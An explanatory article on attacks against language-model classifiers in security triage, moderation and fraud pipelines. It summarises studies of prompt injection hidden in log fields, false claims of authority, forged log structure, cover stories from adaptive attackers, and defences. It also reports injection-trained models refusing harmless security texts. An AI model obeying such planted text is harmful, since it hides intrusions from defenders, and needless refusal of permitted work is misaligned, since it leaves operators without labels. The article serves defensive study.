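# Attacks on language-model classifiers in security, moderation and fraud pipelines

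## What is a language-model classifier in a pipeline, and who can write to its input?

A language-model classifier is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to sort items into predefined categories. The items may be security alerts, emails, uploaded files, social media posts or payments, and the categories may be as simple as "harmless" and "malicious". Organisations use these classifiers in automated pipelines, where one program's output becomes the next program's input. Software often acts on the label without a person reading it first, by closing the alert, delivering the email, removing the post or releasing the payment.

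Keyword filters and older statistical classifiers have done this work for decades and still do much of it. Language models are attractive because they can handle text that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an unfamiliar script or a log line from an obscure product. That flexibility also brings a risk, because much of what a security, moderation or fraud classifier reads comes from the people it is meant to catch, and the model receives their words through the same channel as the rest of its input.

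### From log entry to closed ticket

Suppose a stranger's program asks a company's web server for one administration page after another. For each request, the server writes a log line with the time, the network address, the page, whether the request succeeded, and the user agent, a short text in which the visiting software identifies itself. A collector copies the line to a central store. A detection rule there creates an alert when one address makes, say, more than fifty requests for administration pages within a minute. The alert contains the rule's name, a severity and copies of the log fields that triggered it. Other programs then add context, such as what the server is for and whether the address appears on lists of known attackers.

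The security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, must now decide whether a person needs to look at the alert or it can be closed. Security teams call this alert triage. When a language model does the triage, a small program combines the alert's fields, the added context and a question into one block of text and sends it to the model, which then reads the stranger's user agent as part of that text.

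The model returns a label, often with a probability. Ordinary code then compares this output with a rule and acts on the result. *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026), an article in The Hacker News that draws on customer data from the security company Intezer, gives an example of a very short rule. The code closes an alert if the model puts the probability that it is benign above 0.97, escalates it as a likely incident if the probability is below 0.6, and otherwise sends it to an analyst. If the model returns 0.98 for the web server alert, the code closes the ticket within about a second. The log line stays in the store, but nobody has a reason to look for it.

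Mail filters, moderation queues and payment checks follow the same outline, with different text going in and a different action coming out.

### Three designs

The quickest way to build a language-model classifier is to prompt a general model. The operator writes instructions that describe the categories, appends the item and asks for a label. The model generates text, and a program extracts the label from it. This needs no training data, and the operator can change the policy in an afternoon by rewriting the prompt. The model can also give reasons for an analyst to check. But generating text takes time and money, and the output sometimes isn't in the format the next program expects.

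An organisation with a long record of past decisions can fine-tune a model instead. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples, in this case old items paired with analysts' verdicts. It adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded verdicts more probable, by lowering the sum of −log p(y|x) over the examples, where x is the item, y is the recorded label and p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to that label. A fairly small model trained this way can do well on the kinds of case that are common in the record, but it also learns the record's mistakes and has little information about new kinds of attack. The record also gives attackers a second way to influence the model, since anyone who can insert or alter training examples can change its behaviour, which is called poisoning.

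A decision model, the newest of the three designs, returns a probability for each answer on a fixed list and writes no text. Not all vendors have described how their products calculate these probabilities, but a language model usually computes a score zᵢ for each permitted answer i, and the probability of that answer is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all the answers. Because the probabilities add up to one, an alert that fits none of the listed answers still has all its probability divided among them, and one answer still ranks highest, unless the operator included an answer such as "cannot tell".

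These designs overlap in practice. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reports that Microsoft built its decision model by further training Qwen3.5-9B, an openly downloadable general model with nine billion parameters. An operator can also get something close to a decision model without further training, by asking a general model for a one-word answer and reading the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

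### Decision models as products

The category is only a few months old. TypeSafe AI introduced Jev on 15 September 2026 and called it a "System One" model, after Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. *TypeSafe Jev* (Constantin, 2026) describes a model that returns decisions with confidence scores instead of text. An application sends Jev context and a set of questions, which Jev evaluates in parallel. Firerun's *Netlify's AI Gateway Gets a Model Built to Decide, Not Chat* (2026) lists three question types. A "choice" picks one option from a declared set, a "score" rates the item on ordered levels, and a "noul" gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The questions share up to roughly 150,000 characters of context, and an answer takes between 70 and 500 milliseconds.

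Competitors followed within weeks. OpenAI announced a Decisions API at its developer conference and opened it for public testing on 6 October. Cribl, a company that handles log data, released a small set of add-on weights that turns an existing model into a decision model on the user's own machine. By 13 October, Microsoft was selling Microsoft-Decision-1 at the same price as Jev. Microsoft's model answers yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and ratings, and it can grade another model's work against a rubric. According to Smith, Microsoft claims the highest accuracy across 36 benchmarks with nearly 150,000 questions, and a median response about 35 times faster than that of GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general models. Smith notes that independent validation is still limited. TypeSafe's own comparison, in which Jev ran up to 194 times faster and 445 times cheaper than language models,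 deserves the same caution.

The price matters more than the speed for a SOC. TypeSafe charges $42 per billion input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The Hacker News uses the example of an organisation with 450,000 alerts a year. At 5,000 tokens per alert, that is 2.25 billion tokens, or about $95. Teams used to inspect only high-severity alerts closely because they could not afford more, but at this price a model can label every alert.

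Early adoption figures come mainly from Vercel, a web hosting company whose AI Gateway gives developers access to models from many suppliers. According to Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*, nearly 13% of the gateway's paying teams used Jev within 24 hours of its launch there, twice the share for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family in the same time. Vercel said the next test was whether the adoption would last, and so far it seems to have. Plushcap's *Vercel Blog*, an index of the company's posts, lists a 9 November post whose headline begins "Decision models take 26% of requests".

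That headline matches the reported figure of one in four, but the figure covers only traffic on Vercel's own gateway, whose customers are mostly software developers. The headline doesn't give a month, but Vercel publishes such posts about once a month, so the period is probably October. The figure is a share of requests, and because a decision request produces no text and costs very little, the share of spending is probably far below a quarter. It is also unclear how many of these requests relate to security. Vercel's suggested uses for Jev include choosing an agent's next tool, deciding whether a workflow should retry or stop, scoring risk before an action, and sending uncertain cases to a person.

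Because the model must choose from a fixed list of answers, the next program never receives a sentence it cannot parse, but the answer can still be wrong. Some vendors advertise that these models cannot hallucinate, which The Hacker News correctly interprets to mean only that the output always has the promised form. Cribl warns in its documentation that its model can be overconfident and that its answers change with the wording of the question and the options.

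Decision models also give no reasoning for their answers. In *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers*, Rao (2026) asked several models whether it would rain that day. A general model discussed what it would need to know and its own limits, while the decision model returned only a value. (Rao describes Jev's "noul" as simply true or false. Firerun more exactly describes it as a probability between 0 and 1, based on documentation from Netlify, another hosting company that offers Jev.) Rao concludes that the developer has to do the reasoning beforehand, by making sure that everything relevant is in the context. In triage, a log of typed answers with probabilities is easy to store, replay and compare with what later happened, which The Hacker News counts as an advantage over paragraphs of generated reasoning. But an analyst who reviews a surprising closure sees only a number and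 can't tell from it which words in the alert produced it.

### Counting errors when attacks are rare

In triage, the "positive" cases are the real attacks. A false positive is a harmless item that the system flags, and a false negative is a real attack that it labels harmless. Recall is the share of real attacks that the system finds. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks. Product pages most often report accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, but it is close to useless for rare events.

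Take 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks, and compare three imaginary classifiers.

| Classifier | Attacks found | Harmless alerts flagged | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything harmless | 0 of 10 | 0 | 99.9% | 0% | undefined |
| Flags 1% of harmless alerts | 9 of 10 | about 100 | 98.99% | 90% | 8% |
| Flags 0.1% of harmless alerts | 9 of 10 | about 10 | 99.89% | 90% | 47% |

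The classifier that finds nothing has the highest accuracy of the three. The table also shows why even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than a team can handle. If π is the share of alerts that are real attacks (the base rate), r the recall and f the share of harmless alerts that the system flags, then precision equals rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)). When π is one in a thousand, precision depends almost entirely on f, because there are 999 harmless alerts for every real one.

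A threshold is the cut-off at which a probability turns into an action. A team that demands more certainty before closing an alert misses fewer attacks but reads more harmless alerts. The effect of a threshold also depends on the base rate. Suppose a rule closes an alert when the model puts the probability of "benign" above 0.97. In the example above, 99.9% of alerts are benign, so a model that ignored the alert and always returned the base rate would output 0.999, and the rule would close every alert, including attacks. Intezer's customers seem to face a higher rate of real incidents. The company reports that nearly 1% of real incidents began as alerts of the lowest severity, or about 54 a year for an organisation with 450,000 alerts. That implies about 5,400 real incidents, or 1.2% of alerts. A model that always returned this base rate would output about 0.988, and the rule would still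 close every alert.

A more defensible threshold is based on costs. Closing an alert without review makes sense when the probability that it is an attack, multiplied by the cost of missing one, is less than the cost of a human review. If a review costs $10 and a missed intrusion costs $100,000, the probability of "benign" must exceed 1 − 10/100,000 = 0.9999. These figures are invented, but their ratio is plausible, and it requires far more certainty than 0.97. TypeSafe also suggests stricter thresholds for irreversible actions.

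All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 90% turn out as predicted. The Hacker News points out that calibration holds on average across a population of similar-looking inputs. An attacker who knows what a benign alert looks like can produce an attack that resembles one, and calibration on past alerts doesn't protect the operator against inputs chosen deliberately.

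### Who writes the input

It helps to go through an item field by field and ask whose text each one holds.

| Item | Fields that the outsider writes | Fields that other parties' systems record |
|---|---|---|
| Web request | user agent, page requested, anything typed into a form | time, network address, response code |
| File | contents, file name, comments and other embedded text | where the file appeared, which program opened it |
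| Email | body, subject, display name, attachments | time of arrival, results of checks on the sending server |
| Payment | note to the recipient | accounts, amount, time |
| Social media post | text, images, profile description | age of the account, earlier reports by other users |

The fields in the right-hand column are safer because an attacker cannot write prose in them, but an attacker can still influence them. For example, a fraudster can choose the amount of a payment and wait until an account is a year old. The fields in the left-hand column take free text, which can carry a cover story or a prompt injection. A cover story is a plausible false explanation that contains no instruction to the model. A prompt injection is text placed in the data a model reads that the model treats as an instruction or as trusted information.

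An attacker can often change these fields without affecting the attack. The author of a malicious program can disguise its code only so far, because the program still has to work. But the user agent usually doesn't affect whether a web attack succeeds, and stolen money arrives whatever the payment note contains. An older filter might have skipped such fields, while a language model processes them as part of its context.

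Text written by an outsider can also reach the classifier indirectly. An alert title may include the name of the suspicious file, which the file's author chose. A ticket may quote the email that prompted it, and the pipeline may include that ticket as background for a later alert on the same computer. If another model summarised the evidence first, the outsider's words, or a paraphrase of them, appear under a trusted heading. In the final input, only a label or a line break may separate the defender's words from the outsider's.

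Fields from trusted tools can also mislead a classifier, even when the text contains nothing designed to deceive it. Intezer triaged 25 million alerts in 2025, and for 82,000 of them it scanned the memory of the computer concerned. About 2,600 of the machines had an active infection. In 51% of those cases, the endpoint protection software, which detects and tries to remove malware on individual computers, had already reported the threat as dealt with. A classifier that receives "malware detected, threat quarantined, low severity" should close the alert with high confidence, since most such alerts are fine. The scans covered only about 0.3% of the alerts, so the 51% may not hold for the rest. Still, the example shows that a classifier can work as intended and close an alert on an infected machine because its input is false. An attacker who can get a false statement like this into the record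 benefits in the same way.

### What an attacker knows and wants

Some attackers know only that a filter exists. Others know which product it is, because the customer or the vendor has advertised it, and can read its public documentation. Outsiders can also get access to some decision models, since anyone can rent Jev at the price its customers pay or download Cribl's weights. An outsider with the same model still lacks the operator's exact question, list of answers, added context and thresholds, which can change the result considerably.

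Feedback helps an attacker at least as much as inside knowledge does. An adaptive attacker sees the system's response and changes the next attempt accordingly. A spammer with a test account can see whether a message arrived, a user can see whether a post is still up, and a fraudster can see whether a payment went through. An intruder inside a company network gets a weaker signal, because defenders don't announce when they close an alert, and continued access may mean only that they are watching quietly. Experiments that give the attacker many tries with immediate answers therefore resemble moderation and fraud pipelines more than a security operations center (SOC).

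An attacker's obvious goal is to get one particular item classified as harmless, which is a false negative. In triage, the damage depends on which other alerts the attack triggered. An intrusion that triggered six alerts stays visible if at least one remains open. It becomes a lost case, meaning a detected attack with no open alert, only when the model has closed all six.

Sometimes the attacker needs a specific wrong label. A pipeline may send "password problem" to a help desk and "suspected intrusion" to the SOC, so an attacker who gets an intrusion labeled "password problem" can route it to people who have neither the tools nor the authority to investigate it. A label is hijacked when text the attacker wrote changes it to one the attacker chose, whichever category that is. The same technique can harm a third party, for instance by getting a rival's legitimate posts marked as abuse.

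An attacker may also be satisfied if the classifier returns no label. This can happen when an item is longer than the model's context allows, when a general model refuses to process offensive or dangerous-looking material, or when its answer is in a form that the next program cannot read. Decision models don't return malformed answers, but they can still fail to return a label because of length limits, time limits or service outages.

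In a flooding attack, the attacker sets off large numbers of false alarms so that reviewers fall behind or stop paying attention while the real attack sits in the queue with the rest. This can work even if no single label is noticeably wrong. The 450,000 alerts a year in The Hacker News' example come to about 1,230 a day. If a tenth of them go to analysts and each takes ten minutes, the team has about 20 hours of review to do each day. If the share rises to three tenths, the total is more than 60 hours.

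### Failing open and failing closed

Every pipeline needs a rule for when the model gives no usable answer. A system fails open if the item then proceeds as though it were harmless, so the file reaches the user, the payment clears or the alert closes. It fails closed if the item stops or waits for a person, as an alert does when it stays open. The terms can be confusing in triage because closing an alert counts as failing open.

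If a pipeline fails open, an attacker can get an item through by stopping the analysis instead of fooling the classifier. Failing closed prevents this but creates a risk of disruption. If every oversized file or unreadable answer goes to an analyst, an attacker can fill the queue by sending broken items, and a bank that blocks every payment during a model outage has in effect shut down its own payment service. Operators often choose between the two by accident, through a default value in the error-handling code. For example, a pipeline fails open if its code records "false" in the "malicious" field when the model gives no answer.

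## Can instructions hidden in the evidence change the label?

Instructions hidden in the evidence can change the label because the model receives the operator's question and the alert as one sequence of tokens. An "evidence" heading above the alert is part of the same sequence, so it does not guarantee that the model will treat the alert only as evidence.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no separate place for text that it must not obey. David C therefore thinks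 that operators can reduce the risk of prompt injection but may never eliminate it.

Developers train chat models to treat text differently depending on its role, such as a user's request or a tool's output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used models' internal activity to measure which role they assign to a piece of text. The text's style mattered more than its label, and injected text that imitated a trusted role was represented inside the model like text that really had that role. The degree of confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed. In one test, leading models almost never failed until the attack included forged reasoning in the style of the model's own, which worked in 60% of attempts. This would explain why a line in a user-agent string that reads like a senior analyst's note can influence a verdict even when the prompt labels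 it as log data.

Decision models have the same weakness, although an attacker cannot make them write anything. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and Akhil P (2026) attacked Laya, an open decision model with 421 million parameters, using 566 synthetic items such as customer messages. They counted only items that the model had answered correctly before the attack. Added instructions made the released model choose the attacker's answer in 59% of cases, and false claims that someone had already confirmed the label did so in 62.5%. After fine-tuning on data that included 109 examples of injections, the rates were still 36% and 37.5%. Commercial decision models may be more resistant. Khan and Akhil P cite a benchmark of hosted models in which one injected sentence determined the model's choice in only 1.8% of cases.

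### Logs record what the attacker sends

Attackers can plant instructions more reliably in security logs than in web pages or shared documents, which the victim's system may never fetch. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that one request can carry both an attack and a message to the model that will judge it, and the server logs both. The message can reach the model even if the attack is blocked. SC Media reports an August 2026 demonstration in which a firewall blocked a request but logged its text, which an AI agent would later read. Malware can also carry messages to the model that judges it.

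SpiderLabs, the research team of the security company LevelBlue, showed that an attacker can plant instructions in a Windows event log without logging in successfully. Anyone who can reach the machine over the network can attempt a login, and when it fails, Windows records the account name and domain they entered. The tester had read that account names were limited to 20 characters, but the recorded event kept 120 characters in each of the two fields, enough for instructions to change the apparent source of the login. When the tester asked a language model to summarise the event, the summary gave the name of a payroll workstation and a false network address, with no sign that the model had changed anything. The raw event still held the correct values in their own fields, but an analyst working from the summary would investigate the wrong computer, and a classifier that received only the summary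 could not detect the change.

The pipeline in this test was a simulation with an unnamed model, and LevelBlue calls the scenario a proof of concept. The only Microsoft component was the Windows event log. Microsoft told the tester that the long fields didn't meet its threshold for immediate servicing. That decision is defensible, because a log should record what a visitor typed, and the error happens later, when a program passes the text to a model.

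Real pipelines shorten, reformat and drop fields, so text that an attacker can write may never reach the model. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster from the DEF CON 34 hacker conference in August 2026, examined this in a real company's pipeline. Seymour listed the attacker-written fields that reach a production SIEM (security information and event management system, the central store that a SOC searches). Seymour then tested whether text in each field reached the AI agents that work from that store, and whether it changed their conclusions. The abstract mentions suppressed detections, decoy investigations and analyses that reach no conclusion, but gives no rates.

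At the same conference, Sophena Wilson of Microsoft presented a triage agent and changed one piece of its evidence in each trial. A single field under the attacker's control could change the verdict, and Wilson reports in *The Weight of Evidence* that the agent's written reasoning stayed coherent when this happened. An analyst may therefore read a sensible explanation for a verdict that an injection caused.

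### A test with 120 malicious logs per condition

Pandey and Bhujang provide the most detailed figures for security labels. For each condition they generated 200 log entries, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. The malicious ones came from templates for common attacks, including SQL injection, logins with stolen passwords and data smuggled out through domain-name lookups. The researchers then appended text to one field of each malicious entry, chosen at random from the fields an outsider can write to. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini label the entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

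The injected text belonged to one of four classes. A direct override was a command to disregard the model's instructions. A false claim of authority attributed the text to the SOC's own staff. Forged structure imitated the end of the log and added a verdict, as though the analysis were already complete. Obfuscated text made an instruction look like encoded data.

Pandey and Bhujang tested each class of injection with no defence and with three simple defences. The first put tags around every field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The third kept the tags, dropped the filter and limited the output to a few fixed labels or sentences. The table gives the percentage of malicious entries for which the injection succeeded. It omits obfuscated text, which never worked, but the averages include it.

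| Task and injected text | No defence | Fields marked | Marked and filtered | Marked, output restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: direct override | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label: false authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Label: forged structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary: direct override | 7 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Summary: false authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary: forged structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
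| Recommendation: direct override | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Recommendation: false authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Recommendation: forged structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |
| Average of all conditions | 26.6 | 17.3 | 13.2 | 11.8 |

Direct overrides, the best-known kind of prompt injection, did not get a "benign" label for any of the 120 attacks. This result is also a rough control, because it shows that the model made no such errors when the injected text was ineffective. The false claims of authority must therefore account for nearly all of the 82 "benign" labels it did give. However, the attacks had obvious signatures, and a model might be easier to sway when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in production.

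A simple simulator that Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier published results predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time. A SOC that tested its classifier only with this familiar attack would have found no failures, even though the classifier failed on two thirds of the entries with a false claim of authority.

Forged structure made 96% of summaries misleading when no defence was in place, but none of them explicitly described the entry as benign. They left out the attack, described it in softer terms or concluded that no action was needed. A monitor that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would have flagged none of them. When one model summarises the evidence and another labels it, the second model's input may not mention the attack.

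The averages of 26.6% without a defence and 11.8% with restricted output include direct overrides and obfuscated text, which made up half of the conditions and rarely or never worked even without a defence. An attacker who used only the other two classes would have succeeded in 50.5% of cases without a defence and 23.5% with restricted output. Restricted output was the strongest defence only when results were averaged across all three tasks. For labels alone, attacks succeeded in an average of 8% of cases when the fields were marked and 12% with restricted output, although with 120 entries per condition, differences of less than about 7 to 9 points may be chance.

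These rates apply to single log entries. If labels failed independently, a 68% failure rate would make about 10% of intrusions with six alerts lost cases, and a 15% rate would make almost none. But failures probably aren't independent when the same model reads the same false claim six times, so the real share would lie between these figures and the rate for a single alert.

Pandey and Bhujang tested only GPT-4o-mini, which was nearly two years old when they published their results in May 2026. They used no logs from a real network.

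### Other models

Newer models can be much better at resisting hidden instructions. *LogJack* (2026) tested AI agents that read cloud logs to find and fix faults, with 160 attack trials for each model. The attacks hijacked Llama 3.3 70B in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 also detected the attack in 128 of its 160 trials. These agents choose commands rather than assign labels, so the rates are weak evidence about triage. Still, the gap between models is so wide that results for GPT-4o-mini probably overstate the danger for the best general models of late 2026. They may not overstate it for small, cheap models such as Microsoft's decision model.

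*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates for injection attacks on production models as late as July 2026. Its benchmark contains 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them with injected text meant to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take control of the output. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three models. Combining input filtering, a more carefully written prompt and output checks cut successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% still worked.

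That is a far larger reduction than the 56% in Pandey and Bhujang's test. Karanjai and colleagues used other models and layered their defences, which may explain much of the difference. Their averages also combine attacks that hide an intrusion with attacks that create false alarms, which a SOC would weigh very differently. They recommend that people continue to oversee security-critical decisions.

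### Marking fields and filtering text

Marking fields as data takes almost no effort, and in Pandey and Bhujang's test it removed most of the damage that false authority did to labels. It had no measurable effect on labels when the attacker forged structure, perhaps because text that imitates the end of a field weakens the boundary the tags are meant to mark. Work by Ye and colleagues suggests a more general limit, since the style of the text often influences the model more than the tag does. Where the protective rule appears in the prompt also matters.

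Filters have a less consistent record. Against forged structure, Pandey and Bhujang's filter reduced spoiled summaries from 75% to 27% but didn't improve labels. In *LogJack*, scanning the input failed because the log format camouflaged the injected text. Karanjai and colleagues got past filters that check one log entry at a time by spreading instructions over several entries, which worked in 76.4% of attempts. David C advises against relying on lists of banned phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. A filter that looks for instructions will also miss a cover story, because it contains none.

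Khan and Akhil P measured how much a filter's success depends on whether its developers have already seen the attack. They wrote their filter using some classes of attack and finalized its code before they had any results for the others. With the fine-tuned version of Laya, the filter reduced attacks from the known classes by 72%, but instructions and claims in new wording by only 27%. They then simulated an adaptive attacker who could see the model's probabilities and choose the best of 34 texts for each item. A typical text got past the filter and changed the answer in 18% of cases, while the best text for each item did so in 84%. An intruder rarely gets such detailed feedback from a SOC, but could get it by rehearsing on a rented or downloaded copy of the model.

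Filters also block harmless text. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing filters on 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks, and the filters rejected between 11.5% and 87.6% of them. When the researchers removed those words, one filter's rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, but another still rejected 86.7%, so the words explain only part of the problem. In security work, words such as "override" and "bypass" appear every day in manuals, error messages and analysts' notes. If the pipeline sends every flagged item to a person, a filter with rates like these could fill the review queue by itself.

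A more thorough method is to remove attacker-written text without trying to judge it. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, presents a version for AI agents that diagnose faults in IT systems. Before deployment, a program sends a unique marker string through every public entry point of an application and checks which log fields it reaches. During operation, the defence replaces the contents of those fields with neutral names such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same name, so the agent can still link twenty errors to one user. People can still read the original log.

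This method stopped every attack the researchers tried on three test applications. It would fail if the setup missed a field, but the defender knows the application and can search it thoroughly. The more serious limit for a SOC is that the method works only when the agent doesn't need the removed text. An agent can usually diagnose a failing server without knowing what a visitor typed, but an SQL injection attempt is visible only in that text. A SOC could still hide fields that don't matter for a particular alert, such as the user agent in an alert about repeated login failures.

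### Restricting the answer

Restricting a model to a fixed list of answers keeps the attacker's words out of reports, and in Pandey and Bhujang's test it also helped with summaries and recommendations. But false claims of authority succeeded more often with restricted output than with marked fields alone (33% against 15%, or about 40 log entries against 18), a gap too large to be chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model is more easily misled by such claims when it has to choose from a short list, but they didn't test this.

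If the effect holds for other models, it matters most for decision models, which always choose from a list. The results for Laya show that restricting the output to a list doesn't prevent a hijacked label. Checking the output is more useful when a model issues commands than when it assigns labels. In *LogJack*, such checks caught some attacks because dangerous commands contain recognisable patterns. A hijacked "benign" label is identical to a correct one, so inspecting the output can't reveal the attack.

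### Training models to resist injection

Developers can also train a model on examples of injections so that it learns not to follow them. Khan and Akhil P did this with Laya, again leaving some classes of attack out of the training. Attacks with unfamiliar sentences then succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 33% for a model that had received the same amount of ordinary training. This was a much better result than the filter's. When attacks changed how characters were encoded, which can be invisible to a reader, the model still lost 20% of its correct answers, down from 25%. When the simulated attacker could choose the best of 34 texts, the success rate was 58%, compared with 5% for a typical text.

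Resistance of this kind can have a drawback that is easy to miss, because a model can avoid following an instruction by ignoring the passage that contains it. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that detects this. In one task, the model has to list every university in a text. The researchers have inserted a question about another university into that text. A model that answers the question has followed the injection. A model that adds the new university to its list has correctly treated the question as data, and a model that leaves it out has ignored the passage.

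Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of models, settings and defences on 1,168 such examples, and no combination did well on both counts. Two Llama models trained with a method called SecAlign were the most secure. They resisted 99.3% of the injections but ignored 26% to 29% of the inserted passages. The researchers then trained the smaller model further, rewarding it for treating the passage as data. On an editing task that this training hadn't included, the share of ignored passages fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, while the model still followed fewer than 1% of the injections. So models trained to resist injections ignore passages at least partly because of what developers have chosen to reward.

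In triage, a passage that the model ignores may be the most important evidence in the alert. Hermon and colleagues propose that a system drop suspicious text when α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec), where α is the probability that the text is unsafe, C_sec is the harm from following it, and C_fid is the harm from losing it when it is legitimate. Losing text is the greater harm for a translation service, while a hijack is the greater harm for an agent that makes payments. In triage, either mistake can lead to a missed intrusion, so the two harms may be similar, which would put the threshold near one half. A SOC can also send the alert to a person, and instructions addressed to a security model are a good reason to do so, because ordinary web browsers don't send them.

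Training a model to resist hidden instructions can also cause false alarms. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) examines two such training methods, SecAlign and StruQ, on small models with seven or eight billion parameters. StruQ teaches a model to separate instructions from data using special delimiters. The trained models refused between 45% and 71% of 31 harmless texts about security, such as guides to authentication and penetration testing, while the versions without this training refused none. The two SecAlign models refused only 3% and 7% of 30 harmless technical texts from other fields, so their problem was mainly with security vocabulary. The StruQ model refused 70% of those texts too.

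Li and Zhao chose difficult texts, including cases where an untrained model had done the task and a trained one had refused, so the percentages show what kind of text causes trouble but don't estimate how often an ordinary alert would. Li and colleagues found that position alone can also cause refusals. When they put two harmless questions in one prompt, a Llama model trained with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Triage prompts often put the evidence after the instructions, where these models seem to have learned to expect an attack.

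If the model refuses to classify an alert, the pipeline gets no label. If the pipeline closes unlabeled alerts by default, an attacker could get an alert closed by including words that trigger a refusal.

Newer training methods may avoid most refusals. Li and Zhao report a false refusal rate of only 0.2% for Meta SecAlign, a later version from Meta. This figure must come from a larger and probably easier set than the 61 difficult texts, where a single refusal would already be 1.6%. But Hermon and colleagues tested the same model and found that it ignored about a quarter of the inserted passages. An operator who counts only refusals would not notice that evidence was being ignored.

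## Can an attacker change the label without giving instructions?

An attacker can change the label by supplying false information about the event, without giving the model any instructions. Suppose an alert shows someone attaching a debugging tool to a live service. The attacker could use a prompt injection telling the model to label the alert benign, or a cover story claiming that the work is approved maintenance. A model that ignores every injected command can still close the alert because of the cover story, since approved maintenance is a good reason to close it.

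Operators often tell a triage model to treat every field as data, not as an instruction. That rule covers commands, but a cover story is data, so a model can follow the rule and still treat the story as true. The model would also need information about which statements come from an unknown person and how much weight to give them.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after reading an unverified claim equal the odds before, multiplied by P(claim | attack) / P(claim | harmless). Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of harmless debugging sessions in past records came with a maintenance note and only 1% of attacks did. A note then divides the odds of an attack by 30, and a model that learned this pattern is right to use it. But attackers can easily write such notes. Once they all do, the ratio becomes 1/0.3, and a note multiplies the odds of an attack by about 3.3. The same reversal can happen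 with any reassuring text that an outsider can write. A maintenance record in the company's own ticket system stays reliable for longer, because an attacker needs access to that system to forge one.

### An attacker who tries again

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared instructions with cover stories in a simulated 200-person company modelled on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure. For each alert, a language model read up to 25 log events and some background, such as a person's role and whether they were on call. Canale prompted the model to treat every field as untrusted data. If the model answered "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the software closed the alert. Canale tested Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small, cheap Google model, and the much stronger Gemini 4.

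Fixed instructions almost never worked. Canale ran the same cases with and without them, and in the harshest version put them in every field an attacker could write in the attack's own events. Flash-lite closed one case because of the text but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and rated cases with injected text as malicious.

Canale then used an adaptive attacker, a second language model that wrote a short text for fields such as a command line or a written justification. It saw only the verdict and tried again if the case stayed open. The table gives the results, with counts calculated from Canale's percentages.

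| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases tested | 46 | 28 |
| Already closed without any added text | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining cases that the attacker tried | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 6 (22%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within four attempts | 10 (37%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within eight attempts | 15 (56%) | not tested |
| Closed by the last attempt under a stricter closing rule | 8 (30%) | 2 (8%) |

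The successful texts contained no instructions to the model. Some claimed that a technical team had authorised the activity, some made it look like a routine check, and some cited a ticket. Nothing in the background information would have let the model look up a ticket. The stricter rule stopped about half of the successful attacks. It closed an alert only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9 and a separate risk score was below 0.9.

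Flash-lite closed 19 of the 46 attack cases without any cover story, and the attacker got it to close 15 more, for a total of 34 (74%). For Gemini 4, the total was 8 of 28 (29%). The difference between the models at the first attempt could easily be chance, because a rate of 17% in 24 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 36%.

Some of the closures may also be due to chance. Canale puts the background rate of changed verdicts in the earlier test at about 10%. If every retry had a 10% chance of closing a case, eight retries would close 57% of cases, close to the 56% for flash-lite. This calculation probably overstates the role of chance, since verdicts can change in either direction and 22% of the cases closed at the first attempt. A control in which the attacker retries with meaningless text would have shown how much the stories contributed, but Canale reports none.

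Most attempts backfired. Flash-lite labeled the case malicious in 85% of attempts, and Gemini 4 did so in 81%. In a real SOC, those labels might alert an analyst before the attacker found a story that worked.

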